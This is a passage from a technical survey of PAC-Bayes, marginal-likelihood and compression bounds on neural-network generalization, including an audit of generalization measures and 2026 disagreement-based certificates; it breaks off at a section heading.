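In practice the posterior is usually Gaussian, so the geometry of weight space matters. A Gaussian can cover the good weights if they fill one compact region, but not if they are scattered in many small pockets. Flatness, in the sense of Dziugaite and Roy, therefore affects how close a Gaussian posterior gets to the best possible bound, but it cannot push the bound below that value.

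Some bounds fall outside the theorem. Those based on Bernstein's inequality also depend on how much the losses vary, and a 2023 bound by Jang and co-authors, derived from a betting game, does not use these averages. Finzi and colleagues' bound for language models includes a term for the variation of the loss, so it is presumably outside too. When the risk is an error rate r, the variance of a classifier's errors is r(1 − r), which adds no information beyond the risk. The exception for variance terms therefore probably matters most for other losses, such as cross-entropy.

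### The minimum mass for a given certificate

By Theorem 2, moving prior probability from classifiers with higher empirical risk to those with lower empirical risk never makes the best bound worse. The proof pairs each classifier under the worse prior with one of equal or lower risk under the better prior, then transfers the posterior's factors from the first to the second. This cannot raise the average risk or, by Jensen's inequality, the divergence.

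The prior's average risk cannot replace this comparison, as the earlier example with two predictors showed. For the bound to be tight, the prior must put some probability on very good classifiers, and it hardly matters how bad the others are.

To find out how much it needs, start from the best value of Catoni's bound at temperature λ,

−λ·ln Z + λ·ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ),

where Z is again the prior average of exp(−r(h)/λ). For this to be at most a target t, Z must be at least

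(1/δ)·exp( −t/λ + 1/(8nλ²) ).

The temperature that makes this requirement weakest is λ = 1/(4nt), and it leaves

Z ≥ exp(−2nt²)/δ.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues apply this to MNIST, with 60,000 examples, a target of 1.5 percent and δ = 0.035. The exponent is −27, so Z must be at least about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. At the best temperature, 1/3,600, a classifier with 1 percent training error contributes only exp(−36), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, per unit of prior probability. Nearly all of Z must therefore come from classifiers with less than 1 percent training error.

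Theorem 3 holds at every temperature. If Catoni's bound can reach a target t, then for any α between 0 and 1, the prior must put at least α·exp(−2nt²)/δ of its mass on classifiers with an empirical risk of at most t/(1 − α). With α = 0.1, that is at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of the mass on classifiers with less than about 1.67 percent training error (the paper prints 1.65). A numerical calculation gives a stricter condition, which requires at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the mass on classifiers with less than 1 percent training error.

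These are tiny numbers, but Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that an uninformed prior would fall far short of them:

| Prior | Mass on classifiers with low enough error |
|---|---|
| Guesses each image's class independently | less than 10⁻⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ |
| Sorts images perfectly into ten classes, then names the classes at random | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sorts images perfectly into 20 clusters, two per class, then labels each at random | about 10⁻²⁰ |
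| The same with 100 clusters, ten per class | less than 5 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |

Only the prior that encodes the ten classes but not their names meets the requirement. The cluster priors fail even though they encode which images belong together, which is most of what a classifier has to learn.

### A sharper bound needs much less

The severity of these numbers comes mostly from Catoni's bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would require less prior mass, and leave the calculation open. For perfect classifiers it is easy to do with the kl bound. With no training errors, that bound is at most 1.5 percent when

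KL ≤ −n·ln(1 − 0.015) − ln(2√n/δ) = 907 − 10 = 897 nats.

A posterior restricted to the perfect classifiers has a KL term of ln(1/mass), so a prior mass of exp(−897), or about 10⁻³⁹⁰, is enough.

This changes the conclusion about the cluster priors. With 20 clusters, the perfect labelling has a KL term of 20·ln 10, or 46 nats. Catoni's bound is 2.0 percent at the best temperature, above the target, but the kl bound is 0.09 percent. Even with 38 clusters per class, the kl bound would stay under 1.5 percent. Only the prior that guesses each image separately still fails, as it must, because under that prior the training labels give no information about new images.

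When some classifiers fit the sample perfectly, a certificate of t requires a prior mass of roughly exp(−nt) under the kl bound and exp(−2nt²) under Catoni's, so the kl bound needs far less prior mass when t is small. Lotfi and colleagues obtained their MNIST certificate of 11.6 percent with a file of about 3,100 bits, which corresponds to a prior mass of roughly 10⁻⁹³⁰ on the certified network.

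So a prior does not have to be as well informed as the MNIST figures imply. But Theorems 1 and 2 do not depend on Catoni's formula and also apply to the kl bound, so a prior still needs exponentially more mass on good classifiers than blind guessing gives them.

### Where the mass comes from

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that a tight PAC-Bayes bound shows that a network generalizes but does not explain why. The best bound depends on the classifiers only through how well random draws from the prior fit the sample, so the reason those draws fit well must come from outside the bound. That reason was ordinary training for the learned prior and, for the simplicity prior, the fact that some short descriptions classify images well. They credit the latter insight to the idea of compression, not to PAC-Bayes theory. They want theorists to build such ideas about generalization into the bounds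 and training objectives.

They also doubt that deep networks have a natural data-free prior that would give a tight bound. The obvious candidate is the distribution of random initial weights. But when extremely wide, fully connected networks have such weights, their outputs stop responding to differences between inputs as the number of layers grows without limit. These networks can't distinguish a 3 from an 8, so a prior made of them would give loose or vacuous bounds.

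One can reply that the prior's mass on good classifiers is the explanation. If random weights are far more likely to produce a function that fits real labels than one that fits random labels, then the architecture has a built-in bias that suits real data. That bias would exist before training and would be one reason networks generalize. The argument about infinite depth doesn't settle the matter, because practical networks have a finite number of layers, and the reply depends on how much mass their random weights put on good classifiers.

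Valle-Pérez and Louis tried to measure it with a bound that does not require optimizing a separate posterior. The bound's main term is the logarithm of the prior's mass on functions that fit the training data.

### The marginal-likelihood bound

Suppose the labels in a two-class problem follow a fixed rule without noise. For a network with randomly drawn weights, let P(h) be the probability that it computes the function h, and let P(S) be the probability that it classifies all n training examples correctly. Bayesian statisticians call P(S) the marginal likelihood, or evidence.

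A learner can draw random networks until one fits the whole sample, then output that network. It outputs each fitting function h with probability P(h)/P(S). The following argument bounds its error.

1. A function with risk above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. Averaged over possible samples, the prior mass of functions that have risk above ε but still fit is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, this mass is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
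3. The learner draws from the functions that fit, whose total mass is P(S). Its chance of drawing one with risk above ε is thus at most (1 − ε)ⁿ/(δ·P(S)).
4. Setting this chance equal to a small number γ and solving for ε gives the bound.

The ε in the last step depends on the sample, although Markov's inequality requires a fixed one. Valle-Pérez and Louis repair this with a lemma of McAllester's, at the cost of an extra ln n. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over samples and at least 1 − γ over the learner's draw,

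−ln(1 − R(h)) < ( ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1).

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, δ and γ are both 0.05, and a random network fits the training set with probability P(S) = exp(−1,000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The numerator is 1,000 + 9.2 + 3.0 + 3.0, so the right side is 0.1015 and the risk is at most 9.7 percent. The guarantee is useful even though a random network is extremely unlikely to fit the training set.

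As in the earlier counting argument, every random network produces exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, so P(S) averages 2⁻ⁿ over them. For coin-toss labels, the bound is typically about 50 percent or higher. It can be lower on real labels only if the architecture gives less probability to other labellings.

Evaluating the formula requires the training data and the distribution of random networks, but no trained network, optimized posterior or compressed file. The guarantee covers a single network instead of an average over random draws, though it allows a fraction γ of exceptions. Because the argument assumes zero training error and bounds the risk only from above, it avoids the obstacle that Nagarajan and Kolter found for two-sided bounds.

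Valle-Pérez and Louis also explain why a bound on functions should be tighter than the usual bounds on weights. Many weight settings compute the same function, and grouping them by function cannot raise the KL term, by the same Jensen's inequality argument that proves Theorem 1. A Gaussian around one trained network covers only a small part of the weight settings that fit the data. The marginal likelihood counts all of them, including copies with swapped hidden units and long valleys of good solutions that a Gaussian can't cover.

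### A sum of earlier mistakes

The marginal likelihood P(S) can also be written as a product of n probabilities, one per example, which shows why the bound works and what it leaves unexplained. Each factor is the probability that a random network fits the next example given that it fitted all the earlier ones. This equals one minus the probability that the idealized learner, having seen the earlier examples, gets the next one wrong. When these error probabilities are small, ln(1/P(S)) is roughly their sum, so the bound is roughly the learner's average error during learning. The prequential code for language models uses the same arithmetic.

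An average over the course of learning is usually higher than the final error, but perhaps not by much. In many experiments, the error of deep networks falls as a power of the number of examples, n^−a, with a between 0 and 1. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the average bound then falls with the same exponent in the limit of large samples, if the learner's chance of error on any one new example stays below a fixed limit under 100 percent. Under a further condition on how much that chance varies, the bound is 1/(1 − a) times the true error. This factor is 2 for a = 0.5 and 1.25 for a = 0.2.

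This is much stronger than being non-vacuous. In experiments on five image data sets, the computed bound also broadly followed the true error across data sets, sample sizes and architectures.

This is an incomplete explanation, though. If the marginal likelihood is a record of earlier mistakes, a high value means the learner made few mistakes early on, which is close to what we wanted to explain. We still need to know why random networks fit natural data so well. Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that random weights strongly favour simple functions and that real labels follow fairly simple rules. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also interprets the bound as capturing the effect of a preference for simple functions.

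Still, the reply to Picard-Weibel and colleagues is partly convincing. Unlike a learned prior, this one has its mass on good classifiers before any training, and it comes from the architecture that people use in practice. If the computed values are roughly right, the architecture explains much of why networks generalize, and training mainly has to find one of the many weight settings that fit the data.

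The reply does not apply to other PAC-Bayes bounds. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) notes that PAC-Bayes bounds can be constructed to improve steadily as the marginal likelihood rises, but finds that the strongest bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to both the marginal likelihood and generalization.

### What the Gaussian-process approximation leaves out

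A probability like 10⁻⁴³⁴ is too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead use the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a Gaussian process. This means that the outputs for any set of images have a joint Gaussian distribution, which depends only on how strongly the outputs for each pair of images vary together.

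They estimated these covariances by running randomly initialized networks on the training images, using one network for every ten images. P(S) is the probability that a Gaussian vector with n entries has the right sign in every entry, positive for one class and negative for the other. This probability has no simple formula, so they approximated it with expectation propagation, a standard method. The computation grows with the cube of n, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples.

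The approximation leaves out several things:

- **Width.** The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, so the computed bound cannot show how generalization changes with width. The theorem itself applies to finite networks, if someone could compute P(S) for them.
- **The training method.** The computed bound is the same for every optimizer, batch size and learning rate. Valle-Pérez and Louis regard their effects as second-order corrections to a tendency that the architecture already creates.
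- **Rigour.** Expectation propagation has systematic errors of unknown size, so the computed number is an estimate of a bound and not a risk certificate.

Another gap is that the theorem covers the idealized learner, not SGD. The two do not have to match exactly. Suppose SGD is never more than a million times as likely as the idealized learner to output any given function. Its chance of landing among the exceptions is then at most a million times larger. Dividing γ by a million compensates for this and adds 14 nats to the numerator, or about 0.1 percentage points in the example with 10,000 images. No theorem guarantees even this loose match, but in experiments, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and co-authors found that SGD outputs functions with probabilities close to those of the idealized learner.

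### A learnable class with no useful prior

The marginal-likelihood bound works if the prior happens to suit the data. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) shows that for one of the simplest problems in learning theory, no single prior always gives a good bound, even though the problem is easy to learn.

Their classifiers are thresholds on the whole numbers, which label every number up to some k as −1 and every larger number as +1. Any algorithm that picks a threshold consistent with the sample learns this class. Standard VC theory proves that fewer than 50 examples are enough for an error below 25 percent with 99 percent confidence, however large the range of possible inputs.

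The PAC-Bayes penalty can grow without limit even when the true error stays small. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over N numbers, the labels switch in the middle, and the algorithm puts its threshold at the largest example labelled −1. With n examples, that threshold could be any of roughly N/n numbers near the middle. The best prior has to spread its mass over all of them, so the KL term is about ln(N/n), which grows with N, while the true error stays near 1/n.

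Rounding the threshold to a coarse grid would solve the problem for evenly spread inputs, but for any fixed grid, all the inputs could fall between two neighbouring grid points, making the rounded thresholds useless. Livni and Moran prove that every algorithm has a similar weakness. For any algorithm, sample size and number K, there is a distribution, with labels that some threshold fits perfectly, such that for every prior, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL term exceeds K or the true error exceeds 25 percent.

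The prior may depend on the data distribution, so even someone who knows that distribution exactly cannot find a good prior. But the bad distribution depends on the algorithm, and no single distribution is bad for all algorithms. If the input distribution is known before the algorithm is chosen, about 1/ε well-placed thresholds are enough to get within ε of the true labels, and a uniform prior over them gives a KL term of only about ln(1/ε).

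For that reason, Livni and Moran could not use the usual strategy of finding one hard distribution, and used Ramsey theory instead, which studies regular patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. It guarantees that for every algorithm there is a large set of inputs on which its predictions depend almost entirely on the labels and order of the examples, not on their actual values. On that set, moving one example moves the posterior with it, as in the simple case above, and no prior can stay close to all the resulting posteriors.

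The result means that a PAC-Bayes bound cannot prove that thresholds are learnable for every distribution. It extends to any neural network that can represent thresholds on unlimited inputs, since an algorithm that learns all the functions the network can represent also learns thresholds. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) generalizes it to all classes with infinite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes a learner may have to make when examples arrive one at a time.

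The theorem does not rule out tight bounds on real data sets. A computer that stores inputs as 64-bit numbers can distinguish at most 2⁶⁴ thresholds, and with a uniform prior over these, the KL term is at most about 44 nats. With 10,000 examples and no training errors, the kl bound on the error rate is then about 0.5 percent. For arbitrary algorithms, the theorem takes effect only when the size of the input range is a tower of exponentials roughly as tall as the number of examples. The theorem also assumes that the prior does not use the sample, so it does not apply to a prior learned on part of the data or to a held-out test.

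### No bound is tight everywhere

The other limit applies to far more than PAC-Bayes bounds. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) shows that in the overparameterized setting, no bound computed from the training set and the learned classifier alone can be close to the true risk for all algorithms and all distributions at once. In this setting, the sample is too small to determine the right classifier in the class.

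Two imaginary cases show the reason. There are a million equally likely inputs and 1,000 training examples.

- **Perfect classifier:** Coin tosses decide the true label of every input. The algorithm ignores the sample and, by luck, always outputs exactly these labels. Its risk is zero.
- **Memorizing classifier:** Coin tosses again decide the true labels. The algorithm copies the labels of the training examples and tosses its own coins for all other inputs. Its risk is about 50 percent.

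In both cases, the training labels are random, and the classifier matches them and looks random everywhere else. Nobody can tell the cases apart from the sample and the classifier alone. A bound computed from only the sample and the classifier must be at least about 50 percent to be valid for the memorizing classifier, so it is at least about 50 points too high for the perfect one.

A PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed prior has the same limitation, because it depends only on the sample and the posterior. It could be tight for the perfect classifier if the prior had put a lot of mass on exactly those labels in advance. The prior would then contain an assumption about the data that the sample cannot supply. A hundred fresh examples would also distinguish the two cases, so the theorem does not apply to held-out tests.

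Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that use knowledge of the learning algorithm, as the marginal-likelihood bound does when it assumes a particular kind of random draw. They prove that if an algorithm is accurate on certain overparameterized problems, no such bound can be tight for it on every distribution. A bound may still be tight for the algorithms and data that people use. The near-optimality result for the marginal-likelihood bound is compatible with this because it assumes that the error falls as a power of the sample size, which is true of many natural data sets but not of random labels.

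## Do bounds move when generalization moves? Zhang and Louis's audit

No bound can be tight for every algorithm and data set, but a bound may still rise and fall with the true error on the ones that people use. Researchers have tested this by training many networks with different settings and comparing their errors with generalization measures, which are numbers meant to predict how well a trained network will do on new data. Some of these measures are bounds, often with the constants left out, while others, such as the size of the weights, come with no guarantee.

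### Two large comparisons

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01, so almost all fitted the training data. They then ranked the networks by each of more than 40 measures and compared each ranking with the networks' actual ranking by generalization. They scored the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

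A measure could score 0.36 just by tracking depth perfectly, even if it were otherwise random. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a stricter score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings. This lowers the depth-only measure's score to 0.11. On the stricter score, a PAC-Bayes measure with its prior centred on zero reached 0.36, and a measure called the path norm reached 0.31. For comparison, the true generalization gap with random noise of about two percentage points added scored 0.49.

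Some popular measures tended to rank networks in the wrong order. Distance of the weights from their initial values scored −0.34, so networks whose weights had moved farther usually generalized better. This counts against distance from initialization as a cause of generalization, although the KL term in Dziugaite and Roy's certificate depends on how much noise the network tolerates as well as on this distance.

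Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages hide failures. A theory should hold across all the conditions it claims to cover, so they scored each measure by its worst case. They compared pairs of settings that differed only in learning rate, width, depth, training-set size or data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers). For each pair, they trained networks with ten random seeds per setting and counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change. Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in at least one comparison. A few PAC-Bayes measures did well in some depth comparisons, where most other measures failed.

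Both studies mainly test whether a measure and the error change in the same direction, which is a weak test. A measure passes even if it falls a millionfold when the error falls by one percentage point. Many measures also contain a factor of 1/√n, so they tend to fall as the training set grows, whatever else they capture. And when the error hardly changes, the sign of the change is mostly noise. Dziugaite and colleagues had to discard all but 328 of their 4,000 comparisons of width for this reason. A good measure should barely change in the discarded cases, but a sign test cannot check whether it does.

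### Changing the training but not the error

Zhang and Louis published their audit in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. In one set of tests, they change a single training setting that has little effect on test error and check whether a measure also stays about the same. In another, they change the data in a way that should change the error and check whether the measure changes with it.

Zhang and Louis start with the path norm because many researchers consider it the strongest measure based on the size of the weights. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. Zhang and Louis also divide the sum by n. The rescaling trick that can make a flat minimum look sharp does not change the path norm.

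Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, using three optimizer settings that gave similar test-error curves but very different path norms. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and followed no steady trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew.

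The path norm also kept changing after the networks had classified every training image correctly. It slowly declined with SGD and rose with Adam, while the test error stayed about the same. A likely reason is that training can still lower the cross-entropy by enlarging the outputs, which raises the predicted probability of the correct class. Adam seems to enlarge the outputs more than SGD does.

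The audit's main PAC-Bayes measure, the origin measure, is

√( ( ‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10 ) / n ),

where w is the vector of trained weights and σ is the noise that the network tolerates. (Jiang and colleagues set σ to the largest noise that keeps the training error at or below 10 percent.) This is roughly the penalty in McAllester's bound for a Gaussian prior centred on zero and a posterior with the same noise level. Nobody has trained the posterior to make it small, and its values in the audit are usually above 1, so as a bound on the error rate it would be vacuous.

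To compare many measures, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They took pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculated how much each measure differed within each pair. The table shows their median scores as ratios.

| Measure | Typical ratio between two networks with nearly equal test error |
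|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.0 |
| Origin measure, with noise scaled to the size of each weight | 1.1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Origin measure | 1.7 |
| PAC-Bayes measure centred on the initial weights | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

Much of this spread came from the training settings and not from the random seeds. But a low ratio does not by itself make a measure good. As Zhang and Louis point out, the number of parameters stays constant because it does not depend on training. The ratio also depends on the measure's mathematical form. Taking the square root of a measure leaves every ranking unchanged but turns a ratio of 4 into 2, and a product over dozens of layers will vary enormously even if each factor varies little. The table does show that some PAC-Bayes measures are less fragile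 than others, since the version with scaled noise typically differs by only about 9 percent.

### Changing the weights but not the function

A measure should not give different values to two networks that compute exactly the same function. One could argue for different values when the networks share only the same test error, because they may still make different mistakes. Dziugaite and colleagues give a simple example using a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier. Doubling its weights changes none of its predictions, yet a standard bound on its error grows with the size of the weights. The bound can be informative for the weights found by training, because their size reflects how well the data separate, but it fails if someone rescales them afterwards.

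Many modern networks have a similar property because they contain normalization layers, which rescale the signal inside the network. If such layers follow all the trained weights, multiplying those weights by a constant does not change the output. For these networks, Zhang and Louis prove that training with a fixed learning rate is equivalent to training with an exponentially growing one, provided the weight decay changes to match. After t steps, both networks compute the same function, but the weights trained with the growing rate are α^−t times as large, for a constant α slightly below 1. With α = 0.9999, they are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps.

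They tried this on a fully connected MNIST network. The test error stayed near 10 percent, while the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude.

For the PAC-Bayes measures, this result may reflect the choice of noise more than the theory. If all the weights become a thousand times larger and the function stays the same, the network should tolerate a thousand times more noise, so ‖w‖/σ shouldn't change. In the experiment, however, the final layer's weights were frozen. If that layer received the same noise as the others, its tolerance would have limited σ for the whole network. An optimized posterior with a separate noise level for each weight would presumably avoid most of the growth in ‖w‖/σ.

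### Changing the data

The origin measure is steadier than the path norm when training changes, but it barely changed with the dataset. Zhang and Louis trained the same architecture with the same settings on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error was lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it fell fastest with more data on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. The origin measure gave nearly the same curve for all three. Its formula contains no error rate, so harder data can raise it only through ‖w‖/σ, and that ratio evidently changed very little.

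Wrong labels had less effect on the origin measure than the choice of optimizer. On 10,000 training images, with Adam and a learning rate of 0.01, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the share of wrong labels increased. With SGD at the same learning rate, it stayed between 12 and 13. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the share of wrong labels increased, but at 0.1 it rose.

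The marginal-likelihood bound, which depends on how likely a random network is to fit the training data, did much better. It put the three data sets in the right order and reproduced the different slopes of their learning curves, although Zhang and Louis used two-class versions of the data for computational reasons. Louis helped develop this bound, so it isn't a neutral choice of reference.

The clearest comparison comes from shuffling pixels. Zhang and Louis trained on three versions of 10,000 MNIST images: the originals, the images with one pixel permutation applied to all of them, and the images with each one shuffled independently. Applying the same permutation to every image should hurt ResNet-50, which is convolutional, but not a fully connected network. Shuffling each image independently destroys nearly all the useful information. The ranges in the table cover two optimizers and two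 stopping rules.

| Network and pixels | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound | Path norm | Origin measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, original | 3.1–3.4% | 14.2% | 0.08–0.38 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Fully connected, same shuffle | 3.2–3.4% | 14.2% | 0.08–0.31 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Fully connected, independent shuffles | 48.8–49.8% | 53.2% | 0.11–6.6 | 1.8–2.4 |
| ResNet-50, original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% | 0.02–2,980 | 4.4–15.4 |
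| ResNet-50, same shuffle | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% | 0.02–3,375 | 3.9–13.5 |
| ResNet-50, independent shuffles | 43.7–46.0% | 50.4% | 0.08–117 | 4.1–13.8 |

The marginal-likelihood bound is a loose certificate, at least four times the test error on the original images, but it changes when, and only when, the error changes. On ResNet-50, the path norm and the origin measure barely indicate whether the images still contain a signal. On the fully connected network, however, every value of the origin measure for the independently shuffled images is higher than every value for the others, so the measure fails less completely than the learning curves alone suggest.

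In all these experiments, training and test images come from the same source, as the theory assumes. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (2026) reports that when the test data come from a different distribution, the predictive performance of many measures can change substantially, while a smaller subset stays comparatively stable.

### Taking compression bounds apart

The compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues are harder to criticize because they are non-vacuous and come from networks trained to have short descriptions. Each bound combines the compressed network's training error with a penalty for the length of its file. Zhang and Louis computed these two parts separately for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at different sample sizes. They kept the number of trainable dimensions fixed as the sample size varied, at either 3,500 or 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

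Zhang and Louis found that the compressed network's training error is large and grows with more data until it is close to the same network's test error. The KL term, which measures the length of the file, stays almost constant as the sample grows, on both data sets and at both dimensions.

From the first result, Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound is tight mainly because the compressed network's training error is large. An ordinary network fits its training images almost perfectly and still does well on new ones, and a theory has to limit the gap between its near-zero training error and its test error. The compressed network has hardly any gap left at large sample sizes, so a bound on its test error can be tight simply because its training error is already nearly as high. Zhang and Louis therefore argue that the bound measures the quality of the compression scheme more than it explains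 why the original network generalizes.

This part of the criticism is convincing for large samples. A model with few parameters can fit a small sample well, but it makes more training errors as the sample grows, until its training and test errors meet. The finite-class bound already accounts for that. The compression bound correctly explains why a small model generalizes, but the puzzle was why networks that can fit almost anything generalize.

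It is less clear that a large training error accounts for the published certificates. Training error makes up about a third of the MNIST certificate, just over half of the CIFAR-10 one, and nearly four fifths of the ImageNet one, so it clearly dominates only on ImageNet.

The flat KL term is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the set-up nearly guarantees it. The 3,500 numbers, each rounded to one of seven levels, take up at most about 9,800 bits whatever the data, and nothing in the training rewards a shorter file. The bound divides the KL term by the number of examples, so the penalty still falls as the data increase, and a flat KL term is not a failure of the bound.

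Lotfi and colleagues instead search for the best number of dimensions for each data set, and their file for CIFAR-100 is about ten times as long as the one for MNIST. File length reflects the size of the data set as well as its difficulty, because a longer file loosens the bound less when there are more training images. SVHN has more training images than CIFAR-10 and a slightly longer file (1.3 KB), but its certificate is much lower (36.1 percent).

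The best defence of compression bounds is that they pass a version of the pixel test. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels, the bound got worse for the convolutional network but not for the fully connected one. The marginal-likelihood bound shows the same pattern, unlike the origin measure. In this experiment and in their experiments with random labels and built-in symmetry, changing the data or the architecture affected how short a good description could be, as an explanation based on compression predicts.

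Two weaknesses remain. When Lotfi and colleagues started from a pretrained network, the CIFAR-10 bound improved mostly because the training error fell, while the file hardly shrank. They also did not test the effect of enlarging the training set, the intervention that Zhang and Louis emphasize. Repeating the search for the best dimension at each sample size would show whether the description gets longer as the data support a more detailed rule, but it would still not connect the compressed network to the ordinary one.

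### Should a measure depend on the optimizer?

One objection Zhang and Louis raise to their own position is that a good measure should be sensitive to the optimizer, because the optimizer can affect which solution training finds and how well it generalizes. They agree, and object only to measures that change greatly while the test error and the predictions stay nearly the same. This reply is strongest for the experiment with growing weights, where the function does not change. It is weaker for the comparison of SGD with Adam, because equal test errors do not guarantee equal predictions. Even so, it's hard to see what difference between two equally accurate networks could justify a change in the path norm from 100,000 to 0.1.

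Another objection is that researchers have already repaired many measures, for instance by adjusting them for the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis respond that they tested several repaired versions and still found reversals. However, the repaired PAC-Bayes measure, which uses scaled noise, scores better in their own tests than this response suggests.

The most serious objection is that the Gaussian process behind the marginal-likelihood bound leaves out feature learning. Training changes a real network's internal representation of the images, and on some tasks this strongly affects how fast the error falls with more data. The Gaussian process also ignores the optimizer, so the bound automatically passes the tests that vary training settings and can fail only the tests that change the data.

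Zhang and Louis accept this and describe the bound as a tool for calibration, not an oracle. They propose repeating the audit on tasks where feature learning matters. If some measure of the trained network still followed the error on those tasks but the marginal-likelihood bound did not, that would be evidence for the measure. For now, the bound's success shows that the architecture and the data are enough to predict many broad trends on simple image data sets, but it cannot show why one way of training works better than another.

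### Bounds used as training objectives

The audit mainly tests what Zhang and Louis call post-mortem measures, which are computed from a network after ordinary training. The compression bounds come closest to an exception, because their networks are trained in a form chosen to make the bound small. The audit does not test networks trained by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound, such as those of Dziugaite and Roy or Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, so its results for the origin measure may not apply to those networks' certificates.

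The optimized certificates reflect data difficulty better than the origin measure does. With data-free priors, the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. Unlike the origin measure, these certificates include the training error, and minimizing the bound leaves more training errors on harder data. The training error may therefore contribute as much to the correct ranking as the KL term does. It should also matter less if the weights keep growing after the network fits its data, because the training objective penalizes distance from the prior.

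The KL term alone may still be fragile. On the largest CIFAR-10 network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, switching from the classic objective to the quadratic one made the KL term about eight times as large, while the certificate rose by only 1.4 percentage points. The change in the certificate is tolerable for someone who needs a guarantee, but the change in the KL term is a problem for anyone using it to explain why the network generalizes.

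## Certifying the model that is actually used: work of 2026

A network in use normally has one fixed set of weights, but most certificates so far cover a randomized or compressed version of it, which can be much less accurate. A held-out test covers the deployed network directly, so a new method needs some other advantage, such as saving labelled data or explaining why the network does well.

### Transferring a guarantee through agreement

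In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) leave the deployed network f unchanged and train a second network h, the surrogate, which existing theory can certify. Whenever f mislabels an example, either h mislabels it too or the two networks give different labels. The risk of f is therefore at most the risk of h plus the probability that f and h disagree.

Checking whether two networks disagree does not require the true label, so unlabelled examples are enough to estimate this probability. If f and h disagree on k of m such examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

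R(f) ≤ R(h) + Bin(k, m, δ),

where Bin(k, m, δ) is the exact binomial limit from the held-out bound, with disagreements in place of errors.

The two terms need different data. One uses a labelled sample to certify h, and f can be trained on all of that sample because the bound has no penalty for the complexity of f. The other uses unlabelled examples, which must come from the same distribution and, in the basic version, must not have been used to train either network.

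Bazinet and colleagues certified a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.5 percent and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8 percent. They set aside about 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement, without using their labels. The table gives the certificates for the deployed networks at 99 percent confidence, averaged over five runs.

| Surrogate | Source of its guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
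|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random part of the data | Held-out test on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Trained on a few selected examples (Pick-to-Learn) | Sample compression | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Pretrained network with a compressed update | Description length | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Randomized network with a learned prior | PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |

Other bounds that apply to an unmodified network were far looser. On CIFAR-10, one based on weight norms was about 10²¹ percent, and one based on dividing up the input space was 90.6 percent, slightly above the error of random guessing.

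The tightest certificates in the table come from the surrogate that uses no complexity penalty. It is trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest.

The inequality is loose when the surrogate is much less accurate than the deployed network, because their disagreement rate is at least the difference between their error rates. The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate had a test error of 15.0 percent, 9.1 points above the deployed network's. Even if both terms had been known exactly, the bound would have been at least about 24 percent. In practice, the surrogate's own certificate was 20.2 percent, and disagreement added 14.9 points.

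Labels for the 9,000 disagreement images would have been far more useful, because an ordinary held-out test on them would then have certified the ResNet-18 at about 6.5 percent. The method therefore makes sense mainly when unlabelled examples are plentiful and all the labelled ones are needed for training.

### Larger models and cheaper copies

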